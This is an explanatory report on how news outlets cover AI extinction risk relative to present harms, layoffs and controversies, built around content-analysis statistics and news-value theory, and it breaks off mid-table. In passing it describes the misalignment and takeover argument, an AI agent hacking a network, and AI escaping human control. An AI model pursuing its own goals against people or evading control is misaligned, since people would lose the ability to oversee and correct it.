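# How news media cover AI extinction risk compared with AI harms, job losses and everyday controversies

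## What kinds of AI risk compete for space in the news?

News coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from warnings that the technology could kill everyone to reports about layoffs, faked nude photographs, copyright suits and the electricity that data centres use. Front pages and evening bulletins have room for only a few of these subjects each day. Since OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, some critics have complained that the press ignores the danger of human extinction, and others that it covers little else. Extinction ranked near the bottom of the AI risks that researchers counted in news articles up to October 2024, but in September 2026 it led American network news.

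### Four kinds of story

An existential risk is a danger that could kill all humans or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with introducing the term in 2002. In Torres's hostile reading, the term covers anything that would keep humanity from a hoped-for technological utopia, which is much broader than mass death. Reporters mostly write about extinction. Axios' headline of 9 September 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, is typical.

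Present harms are damage that AI systems already do to identifiable people or groups, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) or injury linked to chatbots. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* lists biased algorithms, AI-generated child abuse images and the exploitation of workers in poorer countries. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found more specific cases in the news: fake nudes of the singer Taylor Swift, and a chatbot called Sarai that encouraged a man named Jaswant Singh Chail to kill the Queen.

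Job losses usually appear in the news as a number. In October 2026, for example, the trade publication Human Resources Director ran *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), whose full headline adds that the labour data "isn't buying it". Many such stories draw on a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put announced cuts for November 2026 at 75,321. Employers attributed 28 percent of them to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That is roughly 21,000 cuts, but the figure is based on the reasons employers gave, and they may have motives for naming AI.

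The last kind, everyday controversies, covers recurring disputes over AI products, companies, copyright, schools and data centres. One example is a headline from the technology site 404 Media, "Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search". The story involves no deaths or job losses, but people who use these tools have reason to be annoyed.

These categories overlap. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a computer network. The break-in harms the network's owner now, and people who worry about extinction also see it as evidence that developers cannot reliably control what they build. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, the French media critic Prévost (2026) listed a hack by a supposed civilisation of machines among the ingredients of one week's "panic" in September 2026, along with a departing researcher's prophecy and a set of extinction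 probabilities.

Researchers who count stories have to decide how to categorize risks that overlap. Allaham and colleagues put the fear of losing control over AI-run financial markets under societal risks, along with job losses and election fakes. They put chatbot advice on building biological weapons under content safety, and a loss of control that ends in nuclear war under existential risks. These choices are defensible, but they affect the total for each category.

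### What the warnings say, and who doubts them

People who warn of extinction fear that companies will build systems more capable than any human and then find that nobody can reliably control them. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces the standard argument to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and to Bostrom in 2014. In this argument, AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each version speeds up work on the next until AI is far beyond human ability, which is called superintelligence. If its goals differ from what people want, a problem known as misalignment, it may pursue them at people's expense, and by then it is too capable to stop. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of these warnings, retells a well-known illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to make the case.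 He has speculated that an AI with the simple goal of making diamonds could kill everyone because human bodies contain atoms it could use. Axios also lists catastrophes that don't require AI to escape human control, in which people use it to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, has said 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. News stories quote these numbers together, but they refer to different outcomes and periods, and none is a measurement. Axios explained that inside a laboratory, "10 percent" can be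 shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

Some authors put the risk much higher. El Louadi reads two 2025 publications, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as treating the destruction or obsolescence of humanity as almost certain, and disputes both. Others give insiders' estimates no special weight. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. This is a fair reason to be wary of deferring to insiders, but it doesn't settle how likely the danger is, because poor forecasters can err in either direction and, if insiders can't be trusted, neither can their reassurances.

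### Agenda-setting, content analysis and framing

The usual reason for caring which of these stories gets space is agenda-setting, the effect of coverage on which issues the public thinks important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen gave the idea its best-known form in 1963, when he wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

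McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, ran the first test of agenda-setting during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues the government should concentrate on, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over the same weeks, they analyzed the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. The emphasis that news coverage gave the main issues correlated with the emphasis voters gave them at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that this does not prove that coverage influenced voters' priorities. The comparison covered only a handful of issues, and the press and voters may both have been responding to the same events.

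Later work provides firmer evidence. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 studies, some of them controlled experiments, and reports that most comparisons find correlations of 0.5 or higher. The effect was weak among people who found a subject irrelevant, and strongest among those who found it relevant and felt unsure about it. In one comparison, the correlation for television rose from 0.05 in the first group to 0.55 in the second. Few people can check a claim about superintelligence against their own experience, and that uncertainty should strengthen the effect of coverage, but only if they think the subject is relevant to them, which they may not.

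To say how much coverage a subject gets, somebody has to count. Content analysis does this by rule: Riffe, Lacy and Fico, in a textbook on the method, describe it as the systematic sorting of content into categories, followed by statistical analysis of the results. The study by Allaham and colleagues shows what the sorting involves, and what falls out along the way:

- They collected the web addresses of 1,218,058 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that mentioned AI.
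- Keeping only national news outlets with a usable rating for political bias left 163,314.
- Paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links blocked most of those, and they could read 42,853.
- GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, found negative effects of AI in 16,312 articles and summarised each effect.
- Two of the authors sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, with almost perfect agreement, and the model sorted the rest.

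The model classified articles less accurately than the human coders did, so the analysis covers only six of the twelve categories, those in which the model caught at least 70 percent of the cases the coders had found. Existential risk, one of the six, appeared in about 7 percent of the 16,312 articles. Newspapers with strict paywalls are probably underrepresented in the sample. An article with one sentence about human extinction also counts the same as an article entirely about it.

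The number of stories on a subject is different from their prominence, which depends on whether they lead the news, how large their headlines are and where they appear on the page. McCombs and Shaw called a television item "major" if it ran for 45 seconds or more, or was one of the first three stories. In newspapers, they looked for the front-page lead or a three-column headline over a substantial amount of political news. Airtime, the simplest measure, is the time a broadcaster spends on a subject.

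The extinction debate's share of a single radio programme can depend on how it is measured. In September 2026, WNYC's *On the Media* put out a 50-minute episode called *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. Its three segments covered the quarrel over AI's power and dangers, companies that flood Reddit to influence chatbots, and how persuasive chatbots are. The extinction debate made up a third of the segments but about 41 percent of the airtime, or a little under 21 minutes. It also came first and was the only one of the three topics in the title.

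In the Chapel Hill study, minor news items matched voters' priorities as closely as major ones did (a correlation of 0.979). The study therefore does not show that prominence accounts for most of the news's influence on the public, and it cannot separate the effect of a big headline from that of steady repetition.

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a story, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame and what to do about it. Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Seventy-two percent chose the safe option when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22 percent chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

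Reporters can frame the hacked network from earlier in at least two ways. They can present it as a security failure, with a careless company to blame and a fine or a software patch as the remedy. They can also present it as a sign that people are losing control of AI, with a race between laboratories as the cause and a pause in development as the remedy. A content analysis might put these stories in different categories, though they cover the same event.

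### Two opposite complaints

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CNN (2023) complained in its media newsletter that news organisations had treated the statement as "just another headline" and that some had left it off their home pages. Within weeks, *TIME* magazine had "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, which Weiss-Blatt cites as evidence of mass hysteria in the press.

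Similar complaints of neglect have continued. Hashim wrote in *The media reckons with AGI* that most journalists respond to talk of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks) with "an eyeroll and a scoff". Hashim compared this with reporters' failure to take climate science seriously for decades after the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate in 1988. *The case for journalism on AI*, by a colleague at Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI, cites Hashim's estimate that only about 20 journalists worldwide cover AI full-time. Both writers have an interest in seeing more AI reporting, though the shortage they describe would affect every kind of AI story. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) treated the subject as one people had dropped. A month later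 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, on a "massive awareness gap with the public". By then the group was paying YouTube creators to raise public awareness.

Those who call the press obsessed with extinction risk usually add that such talk draws attention away from present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that company executives talk up future catastrophe to make documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and that journalists go along because the story is easier to tell than one about statistical bias. A person can think the coverage excessive without accepting this causal claim.

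Many of these complaints appeared in September 2026. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused reporters of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. But the warnings Axios described that month were about systems that do not exist yet and how to control what they can do. From the political right, Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) mocked rival networks for their "latest form of panic".

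Both sides can point to real evidence, partly because a subject can make up a small share of AI stories and still supply the headlines people remember. A *New York Times* column from October 2025, headlined "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World", led Kurtz (2025) to ask in *Apocalypse Now?* why the media were "suddenly freaking out". Weiss-Blatt reports that a *Guardian* article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its best-case companion, according to its writer. Entman's work suggests that a few such pieces can have a large effect because even one passing mention can be highly salient if it fits what a reader already believes. Most readers have grown up with films about murderous machines. Much AI coverage, however, is routine business news. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, contrasts the technology industry's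 complaints about "killer robots" with research from several countries, most of it older than ChatGPT, that found coverage largely positive and led by company announcements.

The two camps also judge coverage by different standards. Hashim asks whether coverage is in proportion to what might be at stake, and by that standard 7 percent looks tiny. Kayser-Bril starts from harms that have already happened, so any space given to a speculative danger has to be justified. A content analysis can measure the share of coverage, but not what that share should be.

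## How much coverage does each kind of AI risk get?

Allaham and colleagues counted news articles from 27 countries and found much less coverage of existential risk than of economic damage, deception or loss of privacy. Existential risk's share was about 7 percent, but that figure depends a good deal on how the risks are grouped and which total is used. Smaller studies, which use other categories, also suggest that extinction was a minor theme. No published count by type of risk appears to cover 2025 or 2026.

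### The 27-country count

Allaham and colleagues worked out what share of the 16,312 harm-naming articles mentioned each of six categories of risk.

| Category | Share of articles | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | jobs, financial markets, deception, election interference, damage to journalism |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | privacy, discrimination, copyright, crime |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | harm to mental health, over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity |
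| Content safety | 8.3% | hate speech, child abuse images, sexual deepfakes, help with violence |
| Existential | 7.2% | human extinction, collapse of civilization |
| Environmental | 1.9% | energy and water use, mining, carbon emissions |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can mention several risks. Economic risks, which cover lost jobs and unstable markets, appeared in 25.3 percent of the articles, about three and a half times as many as existential risk. Privacy (13.6 percent) and discrimination (13.0 percent) each appeared nearly twice as often as existential risk. The researchers concluded that the press cared more about tangible, present problems than about the dangers of superintelligence that public figures were stressing. They called the near absence of environmental stories "perplexing", given how heated climate politics had become.

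Existential risk ranks fifth out of six partly because of how the risks were grouped. The societal category combines six narrower kinds of risk, while existential risk has its own category. The researchers first divided the hand-sorted sample of 1,060 summaries into 30 narrow kinds, and existential risk came eighth, with 38 summaries. Discrimination and political misuse had 37 each, and far fewer summaries covered sexual content (7) or harm to children (2), which critics of extinction talk often name as the real dangers.

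In the full set, which GPT-4o sorted, discrimination had a large lead. The hand-sorted sample may have been too small to show the gap, or GPT-4o may have applied the discrimination label more freely than the researchers did.

### Four percentages from the same articles

The choice of denominator matters even more than the grouping. Existential risk appeared in about 1,181 of 16,312 articles (7.24 percent). The same study provides several other totals to compare that count with, and GPT-4o's list of individual harms provides another way to count.

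| Counted against | Total | Existential risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readable AI articles | 42,853 | 1,181 articles | 2.8% |
| Articles naming any effect of AI, good or bad | 32,439 | 1,181 articles | 3.6% |
| Articles naming a harm | 16,312 | 1,181 articles | 7.2% |
| Individual harms | 47,731 | 1,647 harms | 3.5% |

Someone could accurately cite 2.8 percent to argue that the press ignores extinction risk, or 7.2 percent to argue that the press gives it too much space.

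The first figure is low mainly because only 38 percent of the readable articles named any harm. The search terms were also broad. They included "virtual reality", "driverless car" and "weapons system" as well as "ChatGPT", and an article about a new headset has little reason to mention human extinction.

The last figure (3.5 percent) is lower than the third (7.2 percent) because articles that name one harm usually name others, about three on average. A feature that discusses layoffs and deepfakes and mentions extinction in its final paragraph counts toward the 7.2 percent, but only one of its three harms counts toward the 3.5 percent. The 1,181 articles contained 1,647 statements of existential risk, or 1.4 each. If they also listed about three harms each, about half of those harms were other dangers.

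Counting individual harms also moves existential risk down to ninth of twelve categories, because this list includes the categories that Allaham and colleagues dropped from their analysis of articles. Two of those, malfunctions and misuse of AI systems (6,766 harms) and false or invented information (2,464), were more common than existential risk.

### How reliable is the sorting?

GPT-4o probably overcounted existential risk. In the hand-sorted sample, it found 36 of the 38 harms that the researchers had labeled existential, but also gave that label to about 12 others. If it made such mistakes at the same rate throughout, the true total would be about 1,300, or 2.7 percent of all harms, rather than 1,647.

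GPT-4o did much worse with statements that described no harm. It recognized about five of the 97 that the researchers found in the sample and put the rest into risk categories, so a fair number of the 47,731 items labeled as harms probably don't describe any.

As printed in the paper, the instructions to the model also mistakenly define "existential threats" as inequalities in access to AI, which nearly repeats the definition of the ethics category. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the label instead, since it identified almost every genuine case, but the wrong definition may explain some of its false positives.

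The 7 percent is also a poor guide to what readers saw at the height of the debate, because it is an average over 34 months. Those months include most of a year before ChatGPT existed and the weeks around the extinction statement of 30 May 2023. Allaham and colleagues do not break the shares down by month, so a burst of extinction stories that spring would not be visible in their figures.

### Regions and political leanings

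Existential risk's share varied only modestly between regions. It was highest in Europe, at 9.0 percent of harm-naming articles, with the Middle East at a similar level. North America stood at 6.7 percent, and Africa had the lowest share. (The paper's discussion ranks existential risk fourth in Europe, but by its own regional figures it came fifth there, behind content safety at 11.5 percent.)

Other risks varied more by region. Content safety was 15.6 percent in the Middle East and 6.2 percent in Asia. Societal risks ranged from 43.0 percent in the Middle East to 55.6 percent in Africa, and legal and rights-related risks from 29.5 percent in Asia to 38.3 percent in Oceania.

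These figures cover the English-language press. Of the readable articles, 43 percent came from the United States and none came from Latin America. The Japanese articles come from English-language papers, which may cover different topics from the papers most Japanese people read.

Allaham and colleagues took each outlet's political leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets from left to right. Among articles that named a harm, 9.1 percent of those from outlets on the right mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.8 percent of those from outlets on the left. The gap was proportionally much larger for environmental risks, which appeared in 0.7 percent of such articles on the right and 2.4 percent on the left. Outlets rated "least biased" mentioned almost every kind of risk less often than those at either end.

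Some of the most striking figures come from very few articles. In Oceania, existential risk appeared in 23.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets, the highest share for any region and leaning in the study, but these outlets were a marginal part of the sample there. Right-leaning outlets in Asia also mentioned it more than others did, but that result is based on 25 articles. Neither result is strong evidence about the politics of extinction risk in those regions.

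### Six countries and a different set of categories

In a later paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles in six countries. They used the same news database, for the same months and with nearly the same search terms, so the second study is not an independent check on the first. It is useful mainly because it divides the subject into different categories.

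The risk categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks into seven domains. For each country, the table gives the percentage of articles that mentioned each domain, counting only articles that named a harm.

| Domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
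| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

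None of the seven categories is existential risk. The closest is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 19 percent of articles across the six countries. It covers AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes and AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm, which are the two main parts of the extinction argument. But it also covers systems that work badly or that nobody can explain, so a story about a superintelligence that kills everyone and a story about an unreliable medical chatbot could both be counted in it.

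The 19 percent is too broad a measure of extinction coverage, and it also leaves out some extinction scenarios. An article about a terrorist using AI to design a plague, for example, would most naturally fall under malicious actors and misuse, together with phone scams and plagiarized essays. The researchers gave GPT-4o the finer subcategories but published only the totals for the seven categories, so there is no separate figure for extinction.

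GPT-4o did much better with these categories. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.90 against 300 harms that the researchers had sorted by hand, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study, and it scored 1.00 on system safety. Outsiders cannot check the exact instructions because the appendix reprints the earlier study's list of 32 categories, including the mistaken definition of existential threats, instead of the seven domains.

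The country figures also need to be read with care. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71 percent of the Israeli articles, and the Daily Maverick supplied 72 percent of the South African ones, so each of those columns mostly describes one newsroom. In the American sample, four business-focused outlets (Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC) supplied 30 percent of the articles. Forbes alone had 836, more than twice as many as The New York Times. Paywalls probably explain this, since the researchers could read only 17.5 percent of the articles they wanted.

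The clearest political difference in the American sample is within the system safety category. Left-leaning outlets wrote about AI that lacks ability or judgment, such as a ChatGPT with "crude guardrails" that users can easily break. Right-leaning outlets focused on dangerous capabilities, including AI that might annihilate humankind or take control of civilization away from people. Allaham and colleagues give these as examples but do not count them. The examples are consistent with the gap between 9.1 and 6.8 percent in the 27-country study, but the two samples overlap.

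Right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination and toxicity in 36.1 percent of their articles and left-leaning outlets in 24.9 percent, but this category combines different concerns. Several articles in right-leaning outlets claimed that AI was biased against conservatives, or criticized Google's Gemini for drawing America's founding fathers as people of color. Articles in left-leaning outlets described mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color, and the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, a pregnant woman, after a facial recognition error.

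"Right-leaning" here means a small group of opinionated websites, including Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. They account for 5.8 percent of the American articles, or roughly 460. Fox Business counted as right of center and is in a different group. The results therefore don't describe what most conservative Americans read or watch.

### The year before ChatGPT

Extinction was already a minor theme in news coverage of AI before chatbots became widely known. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded the articles with high agreement, so the results do not depend on a language model.

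The most common complaint, found in 53 percent of these articles, was that AI did not work very well. Worries about power, regulation and oversight appeared in 27 percent, bias and inequality in 25 percent, surveillance and privacy in 20 percent, and fake news and deepfakes in 9 percent. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses, and only "a few" mentioned a threat to the existence of humanity. A separate category for unforeseen risks, or AI as a "run-away train", covered 9 percent of articles and may have included worries about losing control that stopped short of extinction.

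The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and articles that used it tended to criticize it as hype. Ninety percent of the articles were mainly about the present. One exception in The Washington Post suggested that people might have "spawned something we cannot govern", but Vicsek and colleagues found that such gloom made up very little of the coverage, even in that newspaper.

Job fears seem to have become more common in AI news after ChatGPT. In the 27-country study, about 10 percent of the articles the researchers could read mentioned economic risks, compared with 2.4 percent that mentioned mass job losses in the earlier sample. Economic risk is a wider category, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. Extinction came up in "a few" of the 208 earlier articles, perhaps 1 or 2 percent, and in 2.8 percent of the later ones. The samples differ too much for a firm comparison, because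 Vicsek and colleagues chose only articles with AI as a central topic, from three elite newspapers. Still, these numbers give little support to the idea that extinction came to dominate AI news as a whole after 2022.

The number of stories about extinction risk can grow even if their share of AI coverage stays the same. In the ten newspapers studied in *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024), headlines about AI rose from 273 in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 1,409 in the six months after. If extinction risk had kept the same share, a regular reader would have come across it about five times as often. This may partly explain why some people felt that warnings of doom were everywhere while the percentages stayed low.

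### Headlines and tone

Sanguinetti and Palomo built an "AI anxiety" index that scores headlines from 0 to 10. They applied it to 1,682 headlines from June 2022 to May 2023, drawn from a national and a regional newspaper in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany.

The index combines nine features of a headline. A headline scores higher if AI is the grammatical subject, if the verb is one normally used for people, if it refers to the future or to uncertainty, or if it mentions a threat such as AI replacing humans. It scores lower if it names particular people, places or organizations. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, reduces the nine features to three underlying scores, and the index is their sum.

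After ChatGPT's launch, average anxiety rose by 10.6 percent. It fell by 6.8 percent in the national papers and rose by 61.4 percent in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms that had paid little attention to AI were less prepared to cover it calmly. Anxiety did rise clearly in the papers whose AI coverage grew fastest.

But much of the regional jump probably comes from a change in each paper's share of the headlines. The Spanish regional daily La Voz de Galicia, which had the lowest anxiety score of all ten papers, ran 79 AI headlines before the launch, while some other regional papers ran very few. Three of those then increased their output by 10 to 38 times, so their more anxious headlines outweighed La Voz's. Sanguinetti and Palomo discuss individual changes for four regional papers, whose anxiety scores rose by 16 to 59 percent, each less than the group as a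 whole.

The index is also a poor measure of extinction coverage. To detect threats, the researchers used GPT-4o to answer four questions about each headline, including whether it showed AI as able to "uprise and escape human control". They report only a combined result for this question and the other three, which covered dehumanization, obsolescence, and misuse such as disinformation or theft. Headlines also score higher if they are easy to read or use pronouns, because these features are typical of clickbait, although neither has much to do with fear.

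The index also reflects Sanguinetti and Palomo's view that talk of AI as an autonomous force that might destroy civilization misunderstands the technology. Even an accurate, sober headline about a serious extinction warning would therefore tend to score as anxious. Their last headlines date from 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so the study leaves out nearly all the coverage that followed.

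João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied how The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo argued about AI from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They also treated AI's arrival as inevitable but its outcome as open, a framing that Magalhães thinks served the interests of big technology companies. The comparisons show that existential fears had reached serious newspapers on three continents. The university's summary gives no figures for how often the comparisons appeared, so the finding cannot be compared with the 7 percent.

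Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, used software to score the words in 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. Language about the future became more positive over the seven years, most strongly in centrist outlets, although the overall tone became slightly more negative. If extinction had been crowding out other AI stories, one might expect language about the future to have darkened. Around the launch of ChatGPT, tone shifted more positively in left-leaning and centrist outlets than in right-leaning ones.

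The search required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it missed articles that mentioned only ChatGPT or "large language models", which became more common toward the end of the study period. Word scores also don't distinguish warnings about extinction from warnings about layoffs. Given these limitations, Paluch's result suggests, but doesn't prove, that the press was not obsessed with doom, at least until the end of 2024.

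### Since October 2024, and on television

Publication dates can make this research look more current than it is. Vicsek and colleagues' 2026 study covers articles from 2021 and 2022, and Paluch's study from the same year uses a sample that ends in 2024. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) identifies six narratives in English and Spanish news, including "AI versus human", surveillance and technology as business, but has no separate category for extinction.

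The 7 percent figure covers a period that ended almost two years before extinction risk was the lead story on American network news in September 2026. The share has very likely been higher at times since then. It may not have risen steadily, because layoffs, chatbot lawsuits and data center disputes have also produced many stories, which increase the total the share is measured against.

There is even less data on television coverage. The Columbia Journalism Review found that American stations began running stories about chatbots almost daily in early 2023. Business channels, led by CNBC, covered ChatGPT more than the cable news channels did, and CNN and Fox News covered it more than MSNBC. The data came from the GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide and also supplied the article URLs for the two studies by Allaham and colleagues.

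The GDELT Project's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Holding Steady On Business TV News Channels* describes a similar split. Mainstream channels rarely mentioned OpenAI or ChatGPT, while one CNBC program, *Squawk on the Street*, accounted for 11.6 percent of all mentions on the six channels tracked. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) reports that the company had largely dropped out of television coverage by April 2024.

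These searches find only items that name OpenAI or ChatGPT, so they would miss an interview about superintelligence that mentioned neither. They also cannot separate an item about OpenAI's finances from one about human extinction. Still, the results suggest that American television treated AI largely as a business story in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release.

Better counts exist for other subjects. Media Matters, a group that monitors American media, counts the minutes that the broadcast networks spend on climate change each year, and found that they fell from 771 in 2024 to 505 in 2025. The GDELT Project has measured airtime for the word "Trump" over 15 years, and found about 20,000 hours on CNN alone. Nobody appears to have published anything similar for AI risks. Extinction risk led the network news in September 2026, but without such a count it is unclear how many minutes it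 had received in the months before, or how that compared with layoffs and deepfakes.

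## How do editors decide what is news, and how does extinction risk fare by those rules?

Many journalists, asked to define news, say they know it when they see it. *What is news?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2016) quotes another common answer, "Because it just is!" Media researchers have tried to be more exact by identifying the features, called news values, that make journalists more likely to select a story. A forecast that AI will kill everyone within a decade has few of these features apart from its enormous scale, but a story about a researcher resigning over the same danger has most of them.

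### The twelve factors of 1965

The best-known list comes from *The Structure of Foreign News*, by Galtung and Ruge (1965), two researchers at the Peace Research Institute in Oslo. They compared the world's events to radio stations broadcasting at once, of which a listener can follow only a few. From this comparison they derived eight factors that they expected to apply in any culture. They added four more, the last four in the table, that they thought mattered at least in "the northwestern corner of the world".

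| Factor | An event is more likely to become news if... |
|---|---|
| Frequency | it unfolds in the time between two editions |
| Threshold | it is large enough, or grows suddenly |
| Unambiguity | it has one clear meaning |
| Meaningfulness | it is culturally familiar or relevant to the audience |
| Consonance | it fits what people expect or want |
| Unexpectedness | it is surprising or rare |
| Continuity | the subject is already in the news |
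| Composition | it balances the other items on the page or in the bulletin |
| Elite nations | it involves powerful countries |
| Elite people | it involves powerful or famous people |
| Persons | particular people appear to have caused it |
| Negativity | its consequences are bad |

Frequency is the least obvious of these and the most important for AI. A murder happens between one day's newspaper and the next, so a reporter can tell the whole story in the morning. A dam takes years to build, and the press ignores the work until the dam opens. By the same reasoning, the press would not report a slow loss of human control over AI until some part of it reached a climax.

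Galtung and Ruge suggested scoring events from 0 to 12, with one point for each factor an event has. Their additivity hypothesis is that events with higher scores become news more often. Their complementarity hypothesis is that an event that is weak on one factor can still become news if it is strong on another. For instance, an earthquake has no culprit, so it has to do more damage than a crime to get the same attention.

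They tested a small part of this on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They predicted that reporters would focus more on leaders when a country was culturally distant. This held for the Congo crisis, where 47 percent of news items mentioned top Congolese leaders and 15 percent mentioned top Belgian ones. But ordinary Cubans appeared in 24 percent of the news items about Cuba and ordinary Americans in 6 percent, the opposite of what the hypothesis implies.

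*International News*, a later critique in the same journal, objects that most tests of the theory ignore data from outside the media. Published stories alone can't show which events editors turned down. The critique adds that the theory as a whole may be impossible to disprove, and the arithmetic supports this. Of the 4,096 possible combinations of twelve yes-or-no factors, 2,510 include at least six. With that many ways to qualify, a researcher can explain almost any published story afterwards. The factors are more useful for describing what makes a story easy or hard to run than for predicting which stories will run.

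### What British newspapers put at the top of the page

Harcup and O'Neill read 711 page-leading stories from ten British daily newspapers in November 2014. They checked each one against a list of ten news values they had drawn up in 2001. Bad news was the most common, in 62 percent of the stories, followed by surprise (49 percent) and entertainment (47 percent). Magnitude, meaning the number of people involved or the potential impact, came seventh, at 23 percent.

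An extinction warning is newsworthy mainly for its magnitude, but more than three-quarters of these stories led a page without it. This doesn't prove that editors care little about magnitude, since very large events are rare and editors may well run nearly all of them.

After the count, Harcup and O'Neill proposed a longer list of fifteen values. They separated conflict from bad news and added exclusivity, drama, arresting pictures or sound, and "shareability", meaning how likely people are to share a story on social media. A story generally needs at least one of the fifteen and preferably several. Their definition of magnitude still includes potential impact, so a warning about the future can qualify. They define relevance more narrowly than in everyday use, as concerning groups and nations that the audience finds familiar or influential, so a danger to all of humanity may not feel like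 news about anyone in particular.

Harcup and O'Neill acknowledge that such lists have limits. Researchers can't tell from a published story whether an editor chose it for its conflict or a reporter added the conflict later by phoning a critic. Chance also plays a part, as when a planned story falls through and an editor revives one that was rejected earlier. Harcup and O'Neill also cite research suggesting that newsrooms are less likely to pursue stories that are expensive to report, and more likely to use well-prepared press releases.

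### Four AI stories on one morning

Suppose four stories reach an editor on the same morning:

- A research group puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at 10 percent, with no new experiment or incident behind the number.
- A large company lays off 4,000 people and says that AI will do their work.
- The parents of a teenager who died sue the maker of the chatbot their child had been using.
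- A safety researcher leaves a leading AI company and tells reporters that the systems it is building could kill everyone.

Each story in the table is scored on seven factors from the two lists, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The scores are the author's judgement, and an experienced editor might change several by a point. Negativity is left out because all four stories are bad news.

| Factor | Extinction forecast | AI layoffs | Lawsuit over a death | Researcher's resignation |
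|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the daily news cycle | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
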